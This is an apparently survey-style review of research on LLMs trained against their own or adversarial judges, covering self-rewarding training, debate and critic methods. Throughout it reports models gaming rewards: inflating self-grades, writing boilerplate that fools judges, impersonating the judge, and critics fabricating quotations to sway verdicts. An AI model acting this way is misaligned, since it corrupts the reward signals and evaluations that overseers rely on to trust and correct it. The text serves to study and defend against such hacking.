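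An early example is *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a 2024 project from Meta. According to *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), the model judged answers to create its own preference data. It then learned from this data with Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Its benchmark scores improved significantly.

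Later experiments use either a live judge, which is the policy with its current weights, or a frozen self-judge, which is a copy of the policy saved before training. Only a live judge is a co-evolving reward, but frozen self-judges are the baseline it would have to improve on.

### Why judging can be easier than writing

Self-judging can help only if a model recognises good answers better than it produces them. In the number puzzle Countdown, making 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 takes some searching, but checking that $(7\times3)-2=19$ takes two steps of arithmetic.

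Stories have no such check, so *Rubric Curriculum RL* tested whether the same advantage exists there. Models with four and eight billion parameters wrote several stories for a prompt, compared them in pairs and picked the one with the most wins. GPT-5.2, an outside judge, preferred these picks to single unselected stories more than half the time, even when the model had only two stories to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the bigger model.

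The same paper splits this advantage into two factors. Take two answers from the policy and let $\mu$ be the average difference in their true quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $\nu$ be the judge's skill, meaning its chance of preferring the better answer minus one half, with more weight on pairs that differ more. Keeping the judge's choice instead of a random answer then raises expected quality by

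$$\text{Gap} = \mu\,\nu.$$

If two answers differ in quality by 0.2 and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, taking its choice instead of a random one raises expected quality by $(0.7-0.5)\times0.2=0.04$. If the judge is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the policy has learned to exploit its errors, expected quality falls by 0.02. For small updates, training on the judge's preferences changes quality in proportion to the same product of the judge's accuracy above chance and the quality gap.

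The gain also disappears when $\mu$ shrinks to zero, however skilled the judge is. This is a form of lost gradient. In self-rewarding training, the policy writes both the chosen and rejected answers, so as its answers become more alike, each pair provides less training signal.

The type of score determines whether developers would notice that the judge can no longer tell answers apart. With absolute scores, every answer ends up near the maximum and GRPO's advantages visibly shrink. *Rubric Curriculum RL* uses pairwise comparisons partly because they force the judge to keep choosing. But if eight answers are equally good and the judge picks a winner at random in every pair, each answer's win rate over its seven comparisons still varies, with a standard deviation of about 0.19. The policy would keep receiving rewards of a normal-looking size, but they would carry no information.

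### When the policy writes its own grade

The most direct form of self-judging uses the policy's own grade as its reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tests this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Wireheading means raising a reward by manipulating how it is measured instead of doing the task. In theory, self-grading encourages this because, if honest work earns at most $r<1$ on average and a grade of 1 is always available, a policy that always gives itself a 1 earns at least $1-r$ more per round on average.

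Africa and Ting compared three conditions over 500 rounds of training. In the first, the model answered a question, graded its answer from 0 to 1, and received that grade as its reward. In the second, it still graded its answer, but the reward came from comparing the answer with the correct one. In the third, the control, it gave no grade.

On news summaries, the reward Llama gave itself rose to about 0.95, while its overlap score against reference summaries stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for the control. On average, the self-awarded reward exceeded true performance by about 0.92 on summaries but by only 0.20 on classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

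The models also overrated their summaries by about 0.55 when their grades had no effect on the reward. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, their overconfidence was close to zero or negative. Cutting the link between grade and reward therefore removed the incentive to inflate, but didn't make the grades accurate. Inflation doesn't always replace learning, since Mistral reached 75% accuracy on arithmetic while still inflating its grades.

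In this experiment, training acts directly on the grade, so any change that makes a high grade more likely earns more reward. A less vulnerable design gets the grade from a separate prompt and trains only on the answer. If the judge is updated along with the policy, it then changes only as a side effect of the policy learning to write different answers.

### Accuracy that peaks and then collapses

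In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested this separated design on school mathematics problems. Their policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote a solution. The same model, with its current weights, then read the problem and the solution and estimated the probability that the reply to "Is the answer correct?" would be yes. The reward was the logarithm of that probability. Rentschler and Roberts used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

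Over six trials, accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, closely tracking the accuracy of a policy rewarded using the correct answers. When Rentschler and Roberts continued training long after accuracy had levelled off, it dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic and disconnected from the problems. Some repeated the final answer many times, and others included the statement that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The judge apparently tended to accept whatever the solution claimed.

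This is disguised hacking. Anyone who had stopped at the peak would have reported that self-judging works as well as true labels.

In the shorter runs, a frozen copy of Qwen produced almost the same accuracy as the live judge, which was updated during training. That is unsurprising, because the live judge's updates included no information about which answers were correct. The long runs all included a live judge, so they don't show whether a frozen one would have failed sooner. But frozen judges can fail too, since accuracy also peaked and then declined with SmolLM3 or Gemma 3 as the frozen judge.

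Rentschler and Roberts next averaged the verdicts of four judges: the live policy and frozen copies of Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. The policy had found patterns of argument that most of the judges accepted. Coste and colleagues' more successful ensembles did not rely on a plain average, and they also used a KL penalty.

### One true answer in a hundred

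Rentschler and Roberts prevented the collapse by adding the correct answer to the judge's prompt for 10% of the training problems. Accuracy then stayed stable through the long run. With correct answers for only 1% of problems, accuracy declined slightly.

They suggest that these problems anchor the judge's idea of correctness. The logarithm in the reward is another possible explanation. A hack might persuade the judge more often than a correct solution does, but fail badly whenever the judge can see the right answer.

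| Judge's prompt | Chance of "yes" for a hack | Chance of "yes" for a correct solution | Hack's advantage in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the correct answer | 0.99 | 0.90 | +0.095 |
| With the correct answer | 0.0001 | 0.99 | −9.2 |

Being caught once loses the policy about as much reward as the hack gains on 97 other problems. In this example, hacking no longer raises the average reward once the judge has the correct answer for about 1% of problems. If the reward were the probability itself, the hack would gain 0.09 or lose 0.99, and the judge would need the correct answer for more than 8% of problems. A reward that punishes confident errors heavily can therefore deter the hack with fewer labels.

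The policy also never received the correct answers, so it couldn't tell which problems had them and hack only the others. In the agreement game described earlier, labels similarly worked only when the judge could not recognise the labelled cases. The approach would be harder to apply to essays, because comparing an essay with a short reference answer doesn't establish whether it is good.

An anchor also protects only what it measures. Rentschler and Roberts trained another policy with two rewards, one for matching known answers to reading questions and one from the policy's own judgment of whether the text supported its answer. On a test where the text contradicts common knowledge, this policy scored 70.4%, compared with 61.8% for a policy trained on known answers alone. But on DROP, one of the reading tests it had trained on, it scored 24.2%, below both the policy trained on known answers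 alone (50.7%) and the original model (33.3%).

### The wording of the judge's question

Small changes in the judge's instructions can determine whether a policy learns the task or hacks the judge. Simonds and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown with a frozen copy of the model as the judge, and tried four sets of instructions for the judge. The judge read only the final answer, which kept the policy from influencing it with commentary.

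Early in training, the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers under every version of its instructions. The policy then found wrong answers that the judge accepted under three of the versions, and its reward diverged from its true score. Only the most explicit instructions prevented this. With them, the policy improved by about 20% over its starting point, as much as a policy rewarded by an exact checking program.

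Simonds and colleagues found the reliable wording by revising the instructions so that the judge would accept fewer wrong answers. They measured the judge's errors with the checking program, so the true answers influenced training through the choice of instructions, even though they were not part of the reward. Developers without such a program might have seen four rising reward curves and been unable to tell which one reflected real improvement.

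Errors by the judge aren't always harmful. On a set of simple integration problems, the judge wrongly accepted about 10% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejected about 10% of correct ones, but the policy kept improving. At those rates, correct answers still earn far more on average. The policy would be rewarded for getting worse if it found a kind of wrong answer that passed more often than correct ones, say 95% of the time. The rate of wrongly accepted answers rose slowly during training, though some of these answers may have been correct but badly formatted, so that the checking program mistakenly marked them wrong.

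In Simonds and colleagues' most self-contained experiment, the model also wrote its own practice problems. Its score on the qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a calculus competition, rose by eight points to 43%, compared with 42% for GPT-4o. The exam has only 20 problems, so the one-point lead means little. The policy then stopped improving. The researchers blame the frozen judge and propose training it alongside the policy. Results in mathematics with a judge that updates during training suggest that this would help only if the judge learned from something other than its own verdicts.

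The wording of the judge's instructions mattered less when the judge was more capable. GPT-4o resisted attempts to exploit it across different instructions. With GPT-4o as the judge, a stronger version of Qwen raised its exam score from 50% to 67%, although GPT-4o itself could solve only 42% of the problems. Simonds and colleagues leave open whether judges will improve faster than policies learn to exploit them.

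#### Asking about the reasoning

A judge given a well-chosen question can also catch a hack that true labels reward. Rentschler and Roberts gave policies the correct answer with each training problem, then gave them random wrong answers with the test problems. A policy trained on labels and one whose judge checked only whether the answer was correct had both learned to justify whatever answer they received. A third policy's judge checked whether the solution led logically from the question to an answer, even a wrong one. This policy mostly ignored the misleading answers and solved more than 80% of the test problems.

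#### Changing the question on a schedule

*Rubric Curriculum RL* changes the judging criteria during training. A frozen copy of the policy compares stories on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. The method adds a new criterion every 100 steps and gives it half the total weight. The researchers chose this interval after training policies on single criteria for 200 steps. In those runs, scores on the trained criterion kept rising, but overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then fell.

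A policy trained on all 13 criteria from the start showed some of the usual signs of hacking. Its score for repeated phrases rose from 11.5 to 13.6, while the score for the policy with the changing list fell to 7.5. This was also the policy that put stray tokens into some of its stories.

The researchers tested gradually adding criteria and pairwise comparison separately. The story column shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's, and the health column shows the gain on a test of medical conversations.

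| Scoring method | Criteria | Stories preferred | Health gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores | All at once | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Absolute scores | Added gradually | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Pairwise comparisons | All at once | 69.6% | — |
| Pairwise comparisons | Added gradually | 73.9% | 14.6% |

For stories, comparing answers in pairs accounted for most of the improvement, and adding criteria gradually didn't help with absolute scores. For health questions, where criteria such as listing a drug's side effects are easier to check, adding criteria gradually mattered more.

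Three professional annotators preferred the fully trained policy's stories to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons, so the gain doesn't depend on GPT-5.2's judgments. The annotators didn't compare these stories with those of the policy trained on all the criteria at once, so their preferences don't show how much changing the criteria contributed. The schedule for changing the criteria was also fixed in advance. The experiment therefore supports changing the criteria before the policy overfits, but it doesn't show that a judge should learn from the policy's outputs.

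### A verifier that labels its own training data

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, developed a more elaborate form of self-judging that relied on human experts only at the start. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to train a model to write mathematical proofs, which have no final answer to check. Mathematicians scored a sample of machine-written proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor gaps or 0 for a fatal flaw. The developers then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its score. The verifier's reward was $1-|s'-s|$, where $s'$ is the predicted score and $s$ is the expert score.

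A verifier can earn this reward by correctly guessing that a proof is bad, even if it invents the fault it reports. To prevent this, experts also scored the verifier's analyses, and the developers trained a meta-verifier to check whether each reported fault was real. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's predicted scores. But because the meta-verifier's scores were also part of the reward, some of the increase may reflect the verifier learning to produce analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly.

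#### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

Shao and colleagues found that a model asked to write and assess a proof in a single response tended to call it correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. So they trained the proof writer to assess itself as well. The verifier's score for the proof contributes up to 0.76 to the reward. The other 0.24 depends on how closely the writer's own score matches the verifier's and on whether the faults it lists are real. The table assumes full marks for the listed faults.

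| Verifier's score | Writer's own score | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

The reward for honesty is in effect a reward for agreeing with the verifier. If the verifier has noticed a fault, the writer earns more for admitting it than for hiding it, and still more for repairing it. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw that the writer has spotted, as in the last row, the writer gets 0.76 for admitting the flaw and 1.00 for calling the proof perfect.

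#### Replacing the experts

DeepSeek trained the verifier and the writer in alternating rounds. The writer started each round from the verifier's weights, and from the second round on, the new verifier started from a model that could both verify and write proofs. As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. In the last two rounds, the developers replaced human labels with automatic ones. The verifier evaluated each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every fault it reported. If enough evaluations found valid faults, the proof received the lowest score that those evaluations gave. If none found a valid fault, the proof was labeled correct.

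Repeated reading works for faults that the verifier sometimes detects. If each independent reading has a 10% chance of catching a fault, 64 readings miss it about one time in a thousand, but if the chance is 1%, they miss it 53% of the time. If the verifier never detects a fault, the flawed proof enters the next round's training data labelled "correct". The shared blind spots that Wang and colleagues warn about could become permanent in this way. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks, but they don't give a rate.

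#### Who graded the results

The strength of DeepSeek's evidence depends on who did the grading.

| Test | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | Experts | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| Putnam 2024, a contest for undergraduates | Experts | 118 of 120 points |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | DeepSeek's experts | Ahead of Google DeepMind's Olympiad system on the basic half and competitive on the advanced half |
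| 91 in-house problems | DeepSeek's final verifier | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category |
| 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 Olympiad | DeepSeek's final verifier | Scores rose as the model revised its proofs |

The expert grades are strong evidence that the model can write correct proofs. The best human score on the same Putnam exam was 90. To reach these contest results, the model wrote many candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. The proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and for the other problems the model typically identified the real faults in its proofs. This suggests that its checking was fairly reliable on these contests.

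The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini is much weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's model had trained to satisfy a verifier of this kind and the other two had not. The rise in scores during revision has the same problem. None of the tests measures how much the last two rounds contributed. To find out, DeepSeek would need to compare the final model with one trained for just as long on expert labels alone.

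#### Carrying judgment from checkable tasks to open ones

A related method tries to tie a model's judgments of open-ended work to results that can be checked. On its page about the Kimi K2 model, Kimi describes training in which the model acts as its own critic, using a rubric to score its work on tasks such as writing research reports, where no program can check the result. The developers continually update the critic using the policy's latest attempts at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and competitive programming.

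This gives a live judge ground truth, which the judge in the meta-evaluation study lacked until Rentschler and Roberts added correct answers. It relies on skill at judging mathematics carrying over to judging reports. The tasks look quite different, so the critic could grade calculations strictly while still scoring polished prose too highly. A high benchmark score for the finished model can't show whether the skill carries over, because the score reflects every part of training. Repeated outside measurements of the critic's accuracy on reports during training would be more informative.

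### Traits that pass through a judge's scores

A judge can also pass on preferences that developers never intended it to apply. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave two small policies, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, the meaningless task of writing lists of invented words or numbers. Each policy's judge was a copy of its original model, either fine-tuned to favor one animal or given an instruction such as "You love elephants." The reward was the log-probability that the judge assigned to the list. The policy received no text from the judge, and the rules kept the animals' names out of the lists.

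Kim and Choi paired each run with another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that preferred a different animal. After 80 steps, they compared how far each policy's preference had moved toward its judge's animal. They tried 48 combinations of policy, judge type, list type and animal pair, and excluded two because the policy wrote too few valid lists. In 18 of the remaining 46, they found the preference had passed from judge to policy, though one of the 18 narrowly missed the 5% threshold for false discoveries.

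With a judge from the other model family, they detected no transfer in any of the 46 combinations. They also detected none in 16 combinations with eight-billion-parameter judges. One of those judges came from the policy's own family, so sharing a family was not enough for transfer. These results don't prove that transfer is absent, but a comparison across all 46 combinations confirmed that it was stronger from a same-model judge than from one in the other family.

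Small quirks in scoring explain the transfer. A judge with a preference for an animal gives slightly higher scores to lists of invented words that share letters with the animal's name, or of numbers in a certain range. Rewarding those lists moves the policy toward the animal only if the policy's own weights connect the same features to it. A judge copied from the policy tends to have matching connections, while other judges with the same preference score different lists higher. To test whether these quirks cause the transfer, Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges disagreed. Transfer disappeared in both combinations they tried, although the policies changed as much as before.

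The effects were small. A typical transfer changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and it rarely altered the answers a policy gave. Kim and Choi then repeated the experiment with judges that had a preference for being rude, harsh or persuasive. They found transfer at the end of training in six of 12 combinations, but in two of these six the policy had moved away from the judge's trait. The policies' implied choices moved toward the judge's by at most one percentage point.

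These judges measured how probable a text was rather than its quality, so the size of the effect could differ in ordinary self-judging. Their scores correlated almost perfectly with the policy's own probabilities, so most of the reward encouraged the policy to write text it was already likely to produce. The part that carried the trait made up at most 4% of the judges' total effect, too little to notice in a reward curve. The KL penalty didn't stop the transfer because it required only a small change in the policy.

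Developers can screen for this before training by instructing one copy of the judge to hold a trait and another to hold its opposite, then comparing how the two score the policy's early outputs. They could also use a judge from another model family, which appears to block this route, but the policy may still learn to fool that judge. In the meta-evaluation study, three of the four judges that the policy learned to fool came from other families.

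## Experiments with adversarial critics and debate

When a policy and its judge share weights, neither has an incentive to find the other's mistakes. An adversarial critic does, because it earns reward whenever the policy's answer fails. A third component decides whether the answer fails. It may be a validator that checks a specific fault named by the critic, or a judge that reads both the answer and the criticism.

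Developers usually freeze the third party and let the critic learn. Let $J(a,c)$ be the chance that a judge accepts answer $a$ after reading critique $c$. The policy's expected reward at step $t$ is then

$$R_t(a)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\kappa_t}\big[J(a,c)\big],$$

where $\kappa_t$ is the critic at that step. $J$ never changes, but $R_t$ does, because the critic writes different critiques as it learns. This makes it a co-evolving reward even though the judge learns nothing. The critic can expose a hack that the judge would have missed, but it can also exploit the judge's weaknesses itself.

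Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training language models on debates of this kind in 2018. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported an early success, in which judges became more accurate when the debaters had trained to win. Training a single model to persuade had no such effect. But the researchers told each debater which answer to defend, so the experiment didn't show whether debate leads a policy to choose better answers.

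### Debate training at Google DeepMind

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate as a defence against reward hacking in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a language model supplies the reward. They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that solved about 67% of the validation problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

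The policy used a single set of weights to write a solution as "Alice" and a critique of that solution as "Bob". The judge read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six of the votes were in favor, Alice received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The two rewards added up to 1 before penalties for format and length.

Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only for measurement, not for training. They tracked Alice's accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth. An MCC of 1 means every verdict is right, and 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

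When Alice trained against the judge without Bob, her reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily, and her accuracy peaked and then declined. With Bob, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. Peak validation accuracy was 74.7% with Bob and 72.6% without. A policy rewarded with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 percentage points).

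Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, because developers who lack correct answers can't tell when to stop training. They put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison also used few runs: three without Bob, four with Bob and one with the correct answers as the reward.

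In the runs without Bob, Alice hacked blatantly, adding comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions did this once training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debate runs, Alice's late solutions did not contain such comments, although she still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

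An experiment with a fifth of the training data suggests why such hacks spread. Using less data hurt performance on new problems much more when the model was rewarded for correct answers than when the judge set the reward. Kenton and colleagues think this is because a trick that fools the judge may work on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to particular problems.

Part of the stability may have come from slower learning. For debate, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so by any given step she had had less opportunity to learn a hack. A run without Bob at the same low learning rate, trained for longer to compensate, would separate the effect of debate from that of slower learning. Slower learning alone would not obviously explain the higher peak.

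A steady win rate can also hide cycling, so the researchers tested versions of Alice against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training. Alice improved until about 40% of the way through the run and Bob until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently against nearby opponents. This is good evidence that training had settled instead of cycling.

### When the critic hacks the judge

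These results depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and Bob won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton with the same title as the paper, reports that accuracy collapsed. When Bob wins almost every time, the reward provides little gradient, but this failure is at least visible in the win rate.

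The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised Bob for exceeding the limit. Peak accuracy was similar at all three limits. At 150 words Bob used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, but Alice's accuracy remained stable. However, 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error, and the limit blocks only one weakness of the judge, which the researchers had to discover first. Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

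The standard prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions and criticise only errors that changed the answer, but this did not keep Bob honest. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because conceding earned less reward. Bob ended up behaving the same way when told to make the strongest case against Alice. Some later critiques identified steps Alice had skipped, while others quibbled about ambiguous wording in the problem.

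Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then began inventing quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that she had misread the problem, which easily swayed the judge. But the judge's MCC still held up better than it did without Bob. Letting Alice reply to the critique raised accuracy further, almost to the level of debate with the normal judge. Her replies were full of capital letters and accusations, so the extra round improved the verdicts without making the debate more honest. With the normal judge, a reply made no difference.

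Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest Bob can be acceptable, because developers deploy only Alice's first answer. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. This argument works only while correct answers survive Bob's attacks more often than wrong ones.

### Better answers from a worse judge

Wells and colleagues (2026), in concurrent work that Kenton and colleagues discuss, found that a policy can improve even while its critic is fooling the judge. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on harder problems from the MATH collection, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as a frozen judge. The policy became more accurate than one trained against the judge without a critic, but less accurate than one rewarded using the correct answers. The results come from a single random seed.

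In the four-turn version, the judge's agreement with the truth fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. It also learned to call a solution correct in its first turn and attack it in its last, when the policy could no longer reply.

Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse because GRPO and similar algorithms depend on how much more often the judge accepts correct answers than wrong ones. The table shows four invented cases in which 80% of the answers are correct.

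| Situation | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Verdicts that are right | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hacking | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 82% | 0.42 |
| Policy fools the judge | 95% | 90% | 5 points | 78% | 0.08 |
| Critic hurts all answers equally | 45% | 5% | 40 points | 55% | 0.33 |
| Critic wins almost every time | 5% | 2% | 3 points | 24% | 0.06 |

The judge's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the reward, and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is a better one. When the critic hurts all answers equally, almost half of the verdicts are wrong, but correct answers keep their full advantage, so the policy can still learn. The policy has almost nothing to learn from when it fools the judge, even though 78% of the verdicts are right.

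In the third case, the critic's lies do no harm only because the judge still accepts many wrong answers. Once the judge rejects nearly all wrong answers, the critic can win more often only by getting it to reject correct ones. The difference between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers then shrinks and training stalls, which probably happened in DeepMind's runs without a length limit.

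Several differences could explain why the judge stayed reliable in DeepMind's main experiment but not in Wells and colleagues'. Kenton and colleagues point to how hard the problems were. Qwen could already solve most of MATH, so Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. When there are few real errors to find, a critic gains more by learning to discredit correct solutions. However, about three-quarters of Alice's solutions were also correct at her peak, so this is a difference of degree.

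Critique length seems a more likely cause. Wells and colleagues' critic could write up to 768 tokens per turn, several times DeepMind's limit, and DeepMind's critic also hacked the judge when it had no limit. The judge's ability probably mattered too. When Wells and colleagues used Qwen itself as the judge, it took longer to come to reject correct solutions, and DeepMind's weakened judge accepted fabricated criticism much as Llama had. Wells and colleagues partly blame the critic having the last word, but Bob also had the last word in DeepMind's main experiment.

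Neither study varied these factors one at a time. Their findings also partly agree. In both, debate produced more accurate answers than training against the judge alone, and a critic that was not restrained enough learned to fool the judge.

### Critics that must name a checkable fault

A critic gains nothing from empty rhetoric if the developer rewards it only for faults that turn out to be real. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for biographies and computer code in *RLAC*. Their critic reads an answer and names one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a false date or an input that would break a program. An external validator checks only that point. If the fault is real, the critic receives a reward of 1 and the policy receives 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

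An answer is completely correct only if it passes every possible check, so its worst check determines whether it succeeds. If $R(a,c)$ is 1 when answer $a$ passes check $c$ and 0 when it fails, the training objective is

$$\max_{\text{policy}}\ \min_{\text{critic}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(a,c)\big].$$

A perfect critic would always find a failing check if one existed, so running only the check it chose would be as informative as running them all. In contrast, a randomly chosen check on a biography with 27 facts, three of them false, finds an error only 11% of the time.

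The biography experiment used FactScore, which compares individual facts with Wikipedia, as the validator. The table shows results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | — |
| Frozen reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | — |
| Every fact checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
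| Critic chooses the facts | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The critic matched or slightly beat exhaustive checking with less than a fifth of the checks. The people in the test biographies were new to the policy, but FactScore provided both the training reward and the test score, so the test score was not an independent measure.

The code results are more independent because the researchers evaluated the policy on established benchmarks. In these experiments, the critic proposed a test case. Training with the critic raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct from 55.1 to 56.6. A policy rewarded by existing tests scored 55.9, and one trained with a reward model scored 55.3. These gains are small, but the policy trained with the critic used only 2,000 problems, while the other two used about 22,000.

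The validator was essential, because a critic rewarded at random learns nothing about real errors. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts in the biography task with random ones, the share of correct facts fell to 60.7%, slightly below the 61.9% that the smaller Qwen3-4B policy had scored before training.

A reliable validator still helps only with errors that the critic can name and the validator can check, such as a false date. A biography can omit its subject's most important work without stating anything false, so a policy can avoid criticism by saying less.

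### Whether the critic has to keep learning

Wu and colleagues also trained policies against a frozen critic. In the code task, the share of its tests that exposed real bugs fell from 42.3% to 33.9% after three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. Better code doesn't explain the difference, because the policy facing the trained critic improved at least as much. The frozen critic's tests had become minor variations on earlier ones, and the policy had learned to avoid them by simplifying its programs instead of fixing the bugs.

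The effect on the final programs was much less clear. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, the policy solved 150 (91.5%) before training, 151 (92.1%) with the frozen critic and 153 (93.3%) with the trained one, a difference of two problems between the critics.

The biographies show a clearer difference in behaviour. These results are for the smaller Qwen3-4B policy.

| Critic | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
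|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Frozen | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Trained alongside the policy | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

With the frozen critic, the policy removed most of its errors but also lost some correct facts. Wu and colleagues regard its slightly higher share of correct facts as superficial. With the trained critic, the policy included about five more facts per biography, roughly four of them correct. Most readers would probably prefer the fuller biography, but someone for whom avoiding errors matters above all else might not.

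Kenton and colleagues go further and call it essential to train the critic together with the policy. They base this on preliminary experiments in which frozen critics did no better than having no critic, but they give few details of these experiments.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found no clear benefit from a stronger critic in a 2026 study that imitated training by selecting from samples. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers and 50 critiques of each answer, and a weaker model scored every answer-critique pair. The researchers could then simulate a stronger policy by choosing the highest-scoring answers, and a stronger critic by choosing the most damaging critiques.

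On programming problems, selecting the answers that the judge rated highest without a critic lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique reversed the decline. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques added no measurable benefit, either on these problems or on the two other kinds in the study. Arcadia Alignment calls this last result inconclusive because the main analysis covered only 28 questions, too few to detect small effects.

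Selection also can't teach a policy that the critic always overlooks a certain kind of error, although it can find an answer that happens to escape criticism. Training the critic is meant to counter that kind of learning. In real training, a policy faces the same critic thousands of times and can learn how it tends to respond, as Wu and colleagues' policy did. Much of the immediate benefit may therefore come from any competent critique, with updates to the critic becoming important as training goes on. Testing this would require long training runs against frozen and updated versions of the same critic.

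### How much depends on the judge

A critic can help only if the judge responds sensibly to it, so the judge's quality matters. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied the judge's role without a critic by training two small policies on school mathematics problems against several frozen judges. Each judge gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the final answer was correct.

Wang measured each judge's initial skill by its AUC, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. He measured hacking by the rise in the share of wrong answers the judge accepted, as a percentage of the largest possible rise, so 0% means no rise and 100% means the judge accepted every wrong answer. The table shows results for the smaller policy, which solved 33% of problems before training.

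| Judge | Initial AUC | Extent of hacking | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.740 | 97.5% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.844 | 81.6% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.885 | 37.4% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.842 | 67.3% | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.829 | 85.3% | 21% |

Across all 12 pairings of policy and judge, judges with higher initial AUCs were less deeply fooled (rank correlation −0.69). Larger judges did better within each model family, but size predicted performance poorly across families. The three judges with seven or eight billion parameters ranged from 37% to 85%.

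Kenton and colleagues write that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. Wang asked whether hacking depends on this gap or only on the judge's own skill. The smaller policy fooled the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge 3.5 times sooner than the larger policy fooled the 7-billion-parameter one, even though the smaller judge had the bigger advantage over its policy. This favours the judge's own skill as the explanation, but 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the study barely tests judges that are weaker than their policies, which is the case researchers designed debate for.

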